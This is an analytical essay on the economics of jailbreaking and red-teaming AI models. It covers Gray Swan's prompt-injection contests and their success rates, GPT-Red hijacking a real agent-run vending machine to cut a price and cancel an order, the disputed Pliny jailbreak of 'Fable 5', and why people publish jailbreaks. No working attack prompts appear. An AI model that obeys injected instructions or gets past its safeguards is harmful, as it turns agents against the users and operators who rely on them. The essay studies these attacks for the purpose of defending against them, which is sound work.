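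Gray Swan's first contest ran in September and October 2024 with 25 models. Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that open models from Chinese developers were often jailbroken within minutes, far sooner than the best-defended models. Since then, the tasks have changed more than the prizes or the number of models.

In the 2025 agent contest, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for the prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that entrants repeatedly broke every model on every kind of target behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

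Gray Swan held several narrower contests that year. One, on models that read images, produced 14,448 successful jailbreaks, according to the company. Another, the six-week *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, offered $100,000 in cash and other prizes to people who could hack into computer networks by working through coding agents. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, supplied the prizes. In June, Gray Swan also began weekly challenges to build entrants' skills. Gray Swan (2025) announced that it had by then paid out more than $370,000 in all.

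The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe focused on indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models, and they had to keep their attacks hidden from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The table lists these contests alongside King Arthur, in which Stormrae invited people to talk an AI agent into giving up a pot of cryptocurrency.

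| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Gray Swan contest, 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | 10,000 submitted | $40,000 |
| Gray Swan agent contest, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Indirect prompt injection contest | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |
| King Arthur, 2026 | 14,959 | 64,526 | 5 | Over $28,000 |

In each of Gray Swan's two agent contests, the prize money came to about $86 per entrant and between $3 and $5 per successful attack. That is very cheap for the sponsors, although many of the successful attacks reuse the same techniques.

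The King Arthur contest was closer to a lottery, because entrants bought credits to play and 70% of what they spent went into the pot. If their purchases funded all of it, they paid a total of about $40,000 to compete for $28,000. They made an average of four attempts each, compared with nearly 600 in the indirect prompt injection contest and about 900 in the 2025 agent contest. A jackpot attracts many entrants, but when they have to pay to play and only a handful win, most give up before they have learned much about the target. The King Arthur figures come from a press release by Stormrae, which has an interest in making the turnout sound impressive.

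### The October 2026 relaunch

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with its largest prize pool so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, a developer of open models, put up $300,000 for IPI Black, a contest on indirect prompt injection. Kahn reported that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November.

The rules require a human participant to operate each AI agent being tested. Anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't is barred from this contest and future ones. Fredrikson described supervision mainly as a safety measure. Gray Swan builds simulated environments for the tests, tries to break out of them itself, and watches for signs that an agent has found a way to escape.

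The rule also affects who can win. If each agent needs a person's attention, an entrant can't run thousands of them overnight. Gray Swan had gone further in 2025 by requiring people to write every attack by hand. Other contests allow automation. In summer 2026, the security company Tenzai used AI models from the Chinese developer Z.ai to win a three-month contest for finding software flaws, according to Metz in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*. Prizes that depend on volume tend to go to whoever has the best tools and the most computing power when automation is allowed. Restricting automation keeps ordinary people interested, but it also makes the contest less like an attack by a well-equipped criminal.

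The relaunched Arena has a track for beginners, with challenges that stay open between major contests. People who do well can be invited to help test real systems for Gray Swan's clients. The company's announcement, listed in Gray Swan's *Latest News*, describes the $300,000 challenge as a way to find the next generation of red teamers. Part of the prize money is therefore a recruitment cost, which makes sense if the pool of capable searchers is shrinking. A beginner who finds nothing of value in a first contest may still contribute enough later to justify the cost of attracting them.

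### Do the results carry over to deployed systems?

Contests are in some ways easier than real attacks. In the indirect prompt injection contest, entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess much of this. Gray Swan also asked the companies to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, and warn against reading them as real-world attack rates.

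The most realistic scenarios were the hardest to break. Gray Swan built the scenarios for coding agents from records of real coding sessions, and attacks on them had a success rate of 2.5%. The rate was 4.8% for agents using other tools, where a language model had often made up the tools' responses. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on coding agents succeeded less often because those scenarios looked more like the data in the models' safety training. The tasks differed in other ways too, so realism may not be the whole explanation.

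In other respects a real attacker has an advantage over the entrants, who had only three weeks and one message per attack. OpenAI has since trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and tested it on a replica of the contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. So the human results were an upper bound only for people working under contest rules.

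GPT-Red also provides some evidence that attacks developed in simulation can work outside it. After practising on a simulated vending machine, it attacked a real one in OpenAI's office that an AI agent was running. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. The test involved one machine and an unusually strong attacker, so it shows only that such transfer is possible.

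Attacks from contests carry over to other models. Gray Swan selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 contest and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Within ten tries per behaviour, the attacks broke most models on nearly every behaviour. In the later contest, attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that beat the weakest models almost never worked on Opus. A sponsor that wants widely useful findings should therefore pay more for breaks of the strongest models, since a flat payment per break favours attacks on weaker ones.

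In *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), Andy Zou, a co-founder of Gray Swan, argues that fixed sets of test prompts, the usual alternative to a contest, give a false sense of security because the attacks never adapt to the defence. He adds that the weaknesses contest entrants find also appear in products already in use. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, similarly argues that contests are a better way to measure how defences will hold up, since real attackers also keep changing their methods. Both organisations helped to run or analyse the contests, but the point about adaptation is sound. The organisers are also trying to make the tasks more realistic. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes IPI Black as aimed at the agent set-ups that companies use in production.

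Contests are better at ranking models than at estimating how often real attacks will succeed. In the indirect prompt injection contest, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the order of the models stayed largely the same throughout. But OpenAI's o3 may have looked more vulnerable than it was because it joined the 2025 contest late, when entrants had already learned what worked.

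Success rates from different contests cannot be compared directly when they count different things. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, but it counts sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, close to the 3.2% in the later contest. Comparing the published figures would wrongly suggest that agents had become four times as secure.

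### How much depends on a few entrants

The 50 most active people in the indirect prompt injection contest, about a ninth of the participants, accounted for roughly 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with two or three for everyone else. If the same people led on both measures, their success rate per attempt was no better than average. Either they stood out because they made more attempts, or they were more skilled but used that skill on harder targets.

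New ideas came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Each of the first four groups came from a single person, and nine people shared the fifth. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If its author had skipped the contest, the models would have looked somewhat safer, although somebody else might have found the same technique.

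This weakens the claim that a contest measures what a large crowd can do. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a page aimed at AI developers, defends large contests on the grounds that a varied crowd finds techniques from unexpected cultural and linguistic angles. The concentration of results doesn't refute this, because nobody knew beforehand which 50 people would matter, and an open contest is a cheap way to find them. Once an organiser has found them, inviting them directly may cost less than running another open contest. Gray Swan does both. It also runs private contests in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

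Even successful entrants earn little. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, took part in more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year and won $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He told Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* that he began because he found it funny to watch the models fail, and later came to think the testing was important. Prize money alone doesn't explain that much work, and other rewards matter too, including the fast-tracked job interviews that Gray Swan offered to the top ten people in 2025.

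### Whose interests shape the tasks

Gray Swan sells testing and security software to the companies whose models its contests rank. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes. Developers also help design the contests. Anthropic, whose models were the hardest to break in the contest on indirect prompt injection, had proposed that contest and commented on its design. Meta helped develop the scenarios.

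That result is not good evidence of bias. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking, and Amazon and Meta, which also worked on the contest, had some of the more vulnerable models. In the transfer tests, attacks from the contest worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier 51% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But keeping the models anonymous doesn't stop a company from suggesting the kinds of attack it has already trained its models to resist.

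The sponsors' influence is easier to see in the choice of subject. Hijacked agents threaten the sponsors' own customers, and companies hoping to sell agents need to show that the agents are safe. Reflection AI, for instance, lists IPI Black among the outside safety checks on its Beam model. Jailbreaks that help someone make a weapon appear less often in these contests, partly because an organiser can't safely ask thousands of strangers to extract such information and then store what they find.

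In 2025 Gray Swan responded to doubts about fairness mainly by bringing in government experts, who calibrated the automatic judges and heard appeals. Gray Swan (2025) said adding the US institute as a co-judge would help ensure fairness and transparency, though it announced this only four days before the contest closed. Government judges can prevent a sponsor from disputing breaks of its own model, but they have less influence over which models and tasks the contest includes.

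When Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks on 1 December 2026, it said that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control, and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. The company distinguishes these evaluations from the private ones that AI developers commission. Its contests fall in between, since anyone can enter but the developers pay for the prizes.

The organisers also have an interest in the data. In the 2025 rules, Gray Swan told entrants that it did not train its defences on their attacks. Forbes has since reported that the company uses data from the Arena to train two of its products, an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal. The earlier promise may have covered only that contest. Someone who wins $5 for a break may also be supplying training data for a commercial product, which gives Gray Swan a reason to prefer tasks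 that produce many varied attacks.

Independent researchers can't examine most of the successful attacks behind the ranking in the indirect prompt injection contest. After the contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. It published only the test environment and 95 attacks on the open model Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Withholding the rest keeps criminals from getting attacks that work.

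## Reputation as a reward

Many people who post jailbreaks on X or Discord earn no money from them, although they might have claimed a bounty or sold them to a broker. Some also risk losing their accounts. Economists faced a similar puzzle in the 1990s, when thousands of skilled programmers wrote open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and use for free.

### Unpaid work as a signal of skill

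In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) doubted that generosity could explain open-source work, since many of the people and companies who benefited were rich. They reasoned that programmers join a project if its immediate and later benefits together outweigh the time it takes. An immediate benefit might be fixing a fault that annoys them, and giving up the time is easier if they enjoy the work. The later benefits are better jobs, easier access to investors and the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole call these later benefits the "signaling incentive", because programmers get all of them by showing others how able they are.

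They argue that this incentive is stronger when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals a lot about talent. Open-source projects do well on all three. Outsiders can see who wrote each part, whether the problem was hard and whether the solution was clever. With a company's private code, they see only how the finished product behaves, and a supervisor may deserve some of the credit.

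The Apache project, which makes a free program for running websites, lists all its contributors on its site, including people who only pointed out a problem. IBM and other companies hired many of the contributors. Lerner and Tirole drew on three successful projects, so their evidence doesn't show how many people contributed for years and got nothing.

Their account also predicts that volunteers will neglect writing manuals and helping beginners, which bring little recognition because the people who benefit can't judge the skill involved. In jailbreaking, the neglected work is probably checking whether someone else's technique works, how often, and on which models.

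### When a jailbreak shows skill

A jailbreak works as a signal if other people can see it, if it was hard to do, and if they can trace it to one person.

Jailbreaks easily meet the first condition because anyone who can read can appreciate a screenshot of a chatbot breaking its rules, whereas appreciating a software exploit takes training. The audience includes possible employers, since members of in-house red teams said in interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* that they had relied on Twitter when building up their tools.

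People who want an audience work on what they expect others to notice. Lerner and Tirole compare this to fads in academic research, which leave some subjects neglected but also encourage good work on the popular ones, because many colleagues will examine it. In jailbreaking, the audience follows new models from famous companies. A poorly protected model from an obscure developer could be just as dangerous and attract hardly any volunteers. Fads also do less to encourage good work in jailbreaking, because most of the audience can see that an answer looks alarming but can't tell whether it is correct or which model produced it.

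Breaking a well-defended model is better evidence of skill than breaking a weak one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people who post jailbreaks is highly skilled, and that skilled people break a well-defended model half the time while others break it 5% of the time. After seeing a stranger succeed once, an observer should raise the probability that the stranger is skilled from 10% to about 53%. After successes on three such models, it should be about 99%. But if a model is so weak that skilled people always succeed and others succeed 80% of the time, one success raises the probability only to 12%.

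These figures assume that the observer would also hear about failures, but people mostly post their successes. An unskilled person who quietly tries 14 well-defended models has an even chance of breaking at least one, so a long record is much better evidence than one spectacular post. If observers can't tell real successes from fake ones, an unskilled person can post as many as an expert, and the probability should stay at 10% however many someone posts.

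Jailbreaks are often difficult to trace to one person. People interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* described reworking one another's ideas in group chats, which one of them compared to improvised comedy. Most had no organised record of their prompts or results. They partly made up for this by being careful to credit other people, and one insisted that he had only collected and analysed most of the examples in his blog post, not invented them. Open-source programmers have a similar custom, and consider it a serious offence to remove someone's name from a project.

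A dated public post is the simplest way to prove who found a jailbreak first, which gives finders a reason to publish at once. Someone who reports a jailbreak privately and waits for a fix may see another person post the same one and get the credit.

### What searchers say about their motives

Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* in December 2022 and January 2023, before the jailbreak bounties described above existed. They approached the people most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included senior scientists, an artist, a student and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

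Most of them attacked models because it was fun. Curiosity was another common motive, and one person described spending an hour or two on something he hadn't meant to try. Many were also worried about the harm AI might do. One wanted people to understand that OpenAI did not have its models under control, and that the models' defences would fail against a clever opponent.

Money and status mattered less. Some interviewees were professional testers or researchers, and one hoped that his hobby would lead to a job. When asked directly about outside rewards, many interviewees (which Inie and colleagues define as between 7 and 13 of the 28) mentioned credit from others or attention on social media. One had reached about 100,000 people with a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a hip-hop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Only one person recalled being criticised for publishing, and only once.

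Prestige and fun are hard to separate as motives. A former improvisational comedian said that publishing something, watching the response and replying to it was all part of the play. For someone who sees it that way, a private report would be less fun as well as less prestigious.

The study covers only people who shared their work openly, so it leaves out anyone who kept jailbreaks for personal use or sold them. Interviewees may also have been more willing to mention curiosity than a wish for fame. Jailbreaking took less time then, too. Most amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, whereas the people who found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's later classifiers estimated they had needed 27 to 100 hours. People who jailbreak for fun may not be willing to spend that long.

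Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, studied people who look for software bugs, most of whom took part in paid programmes. They asked 56 bug hunters to list the benefits of the work, then asked a largely separate group of 159 to rate how important each benefit was. They converted the ratings into a score for each benefit. The chance that a bug hunter rates one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of the two scores.

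| Benefit | Listed it unprompted, out of 56 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 |
| Enjoyment | 20 | 0.140 |
| Protection from legal action | 4 | 0.118 |
| Flexible work | 16 | 0.095 |
| Career | 11 | 0.091 |
| Community | 3 | 0.071 |
| Helping others | 5 | 0.062 |
| Reputation | 14 | Below 0.062 |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 4 | 0.013 |

In the survey, money ranked above learning as a motive only 53% of the time, but above reputation more than 75% of the time. These results give some support to Sridhar and Ng's emphasis on experience, but not to their emphasis on reputation.

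However, it probably understates the signalling incentive, which in Lerner and Tirole's account includes career prospects. Akgul and colleagues scored career prospects separately, and they came sixth. The researchers also recruited most of the 159 bug hunters by contacting people with public reports on bounty platforms. People who want fame but have no interest in bounties would rarely appear on those platforms, just as people who want only money would rarely have appeared among Inie and colleagues' interviewees. Even so, few of the bug hunters made a good living from bounties. Of the 115 who reported their annual bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000.

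People also publish because they have learned from what others published. In 24 follow-up interviews, 18 bug hunters said they learned by reading public bug reports, and five described publishing as a way of giving back.

Neither study lists opposition to restrictions as a separate motive, though it is easy to find among AI users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing advanced AI systems without telling users when the limits applied, which it estimated affected about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off, and promised to make the limits visible. A person who resents hidden limits may see publishing a jailbreak as a service to other users, and would get much less satisfaction from reporting it privately and helping the company fix it.

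In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, said that jailbreakers discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He also said they promote their work on X, though he called this a subjective impression. A post on X can therefore bring its author both admirers and customers, so someone who publishes a jailbreak without being paid may still be partly motivated by money.

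### Pliny the Liberator and the Fable 5 claim

Pliny the Liberator has become the best-known jailbreaker without revealing his real name. He began publishing his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), which cites *Time* magazine. VentureBeat reported that in May 2023 he started BASI PROMPT1NG, a Discord community where jailbreakers could pool their efforts. It now has more than 20,000 members. He has jailbroken models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and he often posts soon after a launch.

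These posts have brought Pliny the kinds of reward that Lerner and Tirole describe. The investor Marc Andreessen has given him financial support, and he has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. But he is the most famous person in the field, and few others who post jailbreaks can expect to do as well. He has motives besides status. He has said that he wants to demonstrate risks before malicious users exploit them, and he calls jailbroken models "liberated", which suggests that he objects to the restrictions themselves.

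A day after Anthropic launched Fable 5 as an unusually well-protected model, Pliny announced on X that he had liberated it. He posted screenshots and what he said were the model's hidden instructions. People were arguing about Anthropic's invisible limits at the time, so his audience was ready for the news.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that getting past the model's own refusals does not switch off its safety classifiers, which are the main protection against the most dangerous requests. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of Fable 5 and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

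The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. If Fable 5 was supposed to refuse a request and Pliny got an answer anyway, many people would call that a jailbreak, even if the answer was harmless. Anthropic reserves the word for something more serious. The two sides also disagree about facts, such as which model wrote the answers. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a screenshot of a Fable 5 conversation doesn't prove that Fable 5 wrote the answer.

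Anthropic could check the claim against its own records, but it had a strong interest in denying it. Outsiders had little chance to repeat Pliny's test under the original conditions, because Anthropic suspended the model within days and brought it back with a new classifier.

Meanwhile the claim spread as fact. Infobae announced in its headline that someone had hacked Fable 5 within two days, although the article attributed the claim to Pliny. About two weeks after the launch, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks, and did not mention Anthropic's denial. That description would also fit the modest flaw Amazon's researchers had found, but several readers discussed it as Pliny's work. One was not surprised, because Pliny had already broken almost every other model. His record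 may well have been a good reason to believe him, but it also made people less likely to ask for evidence.

The timing of attention explains much of this. A jailbreak posted the day after a launch is news, but one posted after two weeks of checking may not be. If the quick claim is exaggerated, the correction usually reaches fewer people, and an unresolved dispute does little harm to the person who made the claim. Others have little reason to check it, since confirming or refuting someone else's jailbreak brings little fame. People who publish for recognition therefore gain the most from making early, dramatic claims.

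Fast publication does have benefits. Within days of Pliny's post, Anthropic had examined his examples and searched its usage data, whereas xAI had answered a detailed private report about Grok with an automated email. Reputation doesn't always lead to publication. In July 2026, for example, Pliny decided to withhold a technique.

### Recognition from organisations

Companies and contest organisers can check work before recognising it, which makes their recognition more informative than attention on X. The simplest form is a hall of fame, a public list of people who have reported valid flaws. It costs almost nothing, but being listed is weak evidence of skill if everyone who sends in a minor report is included. Apache addresses this by naming everyone and separately highlighting its most committed contributors.

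A contest ranking is more informative because everyone attacks the same models in the same weeks. It is especially useful to people whose ability would otherwise go unnoticed. Lerner and Tirole give the example of a talented system administrator at a small college, who can use open-source work to impress employers. The Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's early contests was in a similar position, since a legal career would not reveal this unusual skill.

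Kahn describes newer rewards at Gray Swan, including training certificates and invitations to help test clients' systems. The certificates are a weaker signal than a high rank, but the invitations are worth more because they give recognized participants paid work.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a loyalty programme that rewards repeated work on security flaws, though not on jailbreaks. The programme has five tiers, with larger bonuses for people in higher tiers, Pogorelec reported. This gives bug hunters a reason to stay with OpenAI when a rival raises its rewards. A tier is less useful than a public ranking for finding work elsewhere, unless other companies can see it and know what it took to earn. OpenAI also multiplies the basic reward for a high-quality report, such as one with a reliable demonstration of the flaw. That pays for careful work that gets little attention online, and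 a similar bonus could make sense for jailbreaks.

Bug hunters seem to value recognition mostly for the opportunities it brings. Akgul and colleagues asked them to rate 13 features of bounty platforms. Invitations to private programmes, where hunters have fewer rivals, came fourth, while systems that award reputation points came twelfth.

A public record also helps people get into the jailbreak bounties that select applicants by experience. But participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so even their best work there does not add to that record.

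### What secrecy costs the finder

Lerner and Tirole's comparison of open and private code applies closely to jailbreaks. If a secrecy agreement prevents someone from describing a jailbreak, outsiders can't see what it did or how hard it was to find. In the example of the stranger with three successes, secrecy would leave outsiders' estimate of the probability that the stranger is skilled at 10% instead of 99%. The company knows about the successes and may invite the stranger back or offer them a job, but rival employers and other jailbreakers don't know about them.

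The developer probably has to make up for this in cash. The finder in an earlier example, who valued publishing a jailbreak at $10,000, would report it for a bounty of about $18,000. If the developer also credited the finder publicly, and the finder valued that credit at $5,000, a bounty of about $13,000 would be enough.

A developer could give public credit for a jailbreak without publishing the technique. It could confirm that a named person, or a known pseudonym, had found a universal jailbreak of a particular model, and describe the standard it had met. Other people would then learn that the achievement was real and difficult without learning how to repeat it. They would have to trust the developer's word, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate how badly its own safeguards failed. It may have a reason to stay silent, so a promise of credit is a stronger incentive if the developer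 makes it before the search begins.

In the survey of bug hunters, restrictions on publishing came fourteenth among the 16 challenges rated, which is some reason to think that secrecy is a minor obstacle for people who want to be paid. But the respondents were rating software programmes, many of which allow publication after a fix, and most already had at least one public report. Restrictions probably matter more to jailbreakers who built their reputations by posting, and to newcomers who have no record yet.

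## Published jailbreaks as a shared good

When someone posts a jailbreak to win recognition, everyone who reads the post gets the technique. In economics, a public good is something, such as street lighting, that one person can use without using it up and that its supplier can't easily keep from anyone. People usually supply too little of a public good because each of them can free ride, or enjoy it without contributing. A posted jailbreak fits the definition until the developer learns to block it, but unlike street lighting, it may harm people who never use it.

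### Who gains and who loses

Users who want fewer refusals gain most directly. A novelist whose AI model won't write a violent scene can copy a published prompt instead of spending an evening looking for one. Researchers gain material for experiments. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) draws 3,900 examples of jailbreaks from two public collections, one of them gathered by Shen and colleagues, to test jailbreak detectors. Rival developers can try the technique on their own models without paying for it. Even the developer whose model failed learns about a weakness, although it would prefer a private report.

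The main losers are the possible victims of misuse, who have no say in the decision to publish. Suppose that 10,000 users each value a jailbreak at $5, for a total of $50,000. If publishing it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100,000, twice the benefit. For a prompt that only makes a chatbot swear, the harm is close to zero. A shortage of dangerous jailbreaks is good for almost everyone, unlike the shortages of public goods that economists normally worry free riding will cause.

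A private report can produce a different public good, a safer model. If the developer fixes the weakness, everyone who might have suffered from it benefits, but only the finder did the work of finding it. People can also free ride on reports. Someone who sees a dangerous jailbreak on a forum may assume another reader has already told the developer.

Some communities try to keep a jailbreak from becoming fully public. The Discord groups whose members asked one another not to post prompts elsewhere worked more like clubs, sharing techniques among members but not with outsiders. They had a practical reason to limit access, because heavy use makes the developer more likely to notice and block a jailbreak, even though one person's use doesn't directly interfere with anyone else's. A club can limit the number of users in a way that isn't possible once someone posts the jailbreak on an open website.

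### Waiting for someone else to do it

*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of commuters who drive past a broken traffic light. One phone call to the authorities would help them all, so each hopes somebody else will make it. Diekmann (1985) modeled this kind of situation as a simple game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

Each of n people decides whether to contribute, without knowing what the others will do. Each contributor gives up c. If at least one person contributes, everyone gains b, which is larger than c. If nobody does, everyone gets nothing. A person is therefore better off contributing only if nobody else does.

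In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person contributes with a probability that makes the two choices equally attractive. Let q be the chance that any one person holds back. A contributor gets b − c for certain. A free rider gets b unless all the other n − 1 people hold back too. The two choices are equally attractive when:

b − c = b × [1 − q^(n − 1)]

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). The group goes without only if all n people hold back, so:

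Chance that nobody contributes = q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If a working jailbreak is worth $500 to each user, and finding and posting one takes two hours that a searcher values at $100, the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b, is 0.2.

| Group size | Chance that each person contributes | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |
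| 1,000 | 0.16% | 20.0% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody does the work approaches c/b, or 20%, even though $100 of work would gain a thousand users $500,000 between them. Almost half the time, two or more people do it, and all but one of them waste their effort. Each person gains $400 on average, exactly what they would get by always doing the work themselves. If the members could take turns, each would gain almost $500 on average.

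A private reward r, such as enjoyment or recognition, reduces the net cost of contributing from c to c − r:

Chance that nobody contributes = [(c − r)/b]^(n/(n − 1))

If each person gets $50 worth of enjoyment from contributing, the chance that nobody contributes falls from 16.7% to 7.7% in a group of ten, and it never exceeds 10% in a group of any size. If the reward is greater than the cost, everybody contributes, and the problem becomes duplicated work. The formula assumes that every contributor gets the reward. If only the first person to post gets the credit, each contributor's expected reward shrinks as the group grows.

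A universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older classifiers took 27 hours to find on average, which at $50 an hour cost the finder $1,350. If a jailbreak is still worth only $500 to each user, then under this model nobody will look for one just to use it, however many others would benefit. A thousand users could cover the cost by paying less than $2 each, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Recognition worth $1,250 to the finder would lower the net cost to $100 and bring the ratio of cost to value back to 0.2. As safeguards improve, free jailbreaks of the best-defended models should therefore come mostly from people with strong private reasons to search, and fewer should come from ordinary users.

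### Where the model misleads

In the basic model everyone faces the same cost, but jailbreakers differ greatly in skill. Diekmann later worked out what happens when costs differ and got a result he called very paradoxical. Suppose two people both value a jailbreak at $500, and an expert can find one for $100 and a beginner for $400. In the equilibrium where each decides at random whether to contribute, the beginner contributes 80% of the time and the expert only 20%. This happens because each person's chance of contributing has to leave the other indifferent between contributing and not. Since contributing costs the beginner $400, the beginner will only consider it if the expert is unlikely to contribute.

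Diekmann doubted that real people behave this way. The same game has a more natural equilibrium in which the expert always does the work and the beginner always relies on it. Jailbreaking communities look more like this, with a few prolific members and a large audience. Confusion over whose turn it is seldom leaves such a community without a jailbreak, but the community depends heavily on those few people. If one of them withholds a technique, as Pliny the Liberator did in July 2026, nobody else may be able to supply it.

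Laboratory experiments also contradict the prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteers. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer. A model that adds some random variation to people's choices can explain this.

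In a large group, a little random behavior can have a large effect. In the example with 1,000 people, the theory predicts that each person contributes 0.16% of the time. If each instead contributed 1% of the time on impulse, the chance that nobody contributed would be less than 0.01%. This probably explains why easy jailbreaks of a popular chatbot appear so reliably. It is less relevant to hard jailbreaks, because hardly anyone would spend 27 hours working on one on impulse.

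Some people also prefer to be the one who helps. To count them, Bergstrom and colleagues put people in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to everyone except one unlucky member. The others had 30 seconds to offer to give up $1, or $4 in some sessions. The first volunteer paid, and the unlucky member then received as much as the volunteer had left. Anyone who offered at the first possible instant evidently wanted to be the one who helped, since waiting would have given someone else the chance to pay.

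When helping cost $1, 22% of people were of this type if helping was anonymous, and 36% were if the experimenters promised to name the donor to everyone in the room. When helping cost $4, recognition raised the share only from 15% to 19%, which could easily be due to chance. The larger increase is also of only borderline statistical significance. The results suggest that recognition attracts volunteers more readily when helping costs less, although being named in a university computer lab is a much smaller reward than fame on X.

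Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that enough people are eager to help that free riding isn't a serious problem, except where a task needs many contributors. Finding a jailbreak takes only one person, but that person must have the skill to do it. Only four people passed every level of Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025. If 36% of skilled people were eager to help, a group of four would have an 83% chance of including at least one of them. At 15%, the chance would be 48%. If only a handful of people in a crowd of thousands could do the work, the crowd may therefore be as likely to lack a volunteer as a very small group.

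Diekmann's players choose without seeing what the others do, but people on a forum can see whether anyone has posted a jailbreak yet. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied this case, in which each person decides how long to wait for someone else to act. Free riding then delays the work, even if somebody eventually does it. Wanting credit has the opposite effect because it gives people a reason to post first.

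Searchers can also share the work. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models volunteers whose individual burden falls steeply as more of them take part. If that burden is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to provide the good. Jailbreakers who rework one another's prompts in group chats may benefit this way, at least while the group is small enough for members to follow what the others are doing.

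Most jailbreaking communities outlast any one jailbreak, so someone who free rides today may want help next month. The owner of a private Discord server can also remove members who never share anything. An open website can't enforce reciprocity this way because visitors can copy prompts without an account. The move from Discord and Reddit to prompt-sharing websites in late 2023 may therefore have made free riding easier, though it also made contributors' work visible to more people.

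### How long a published jailbreak lasts

In 2023, most published jailbreaks hardly spread, but those that spread widely circulated for months. Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts and found that 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine. On average, two accounts shared a small group's prompts in two places over 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. People probably copied and adapted the prompts that worked best, as the researchers suggest, though the prompts that people noticed first would also have had more chances to spread.

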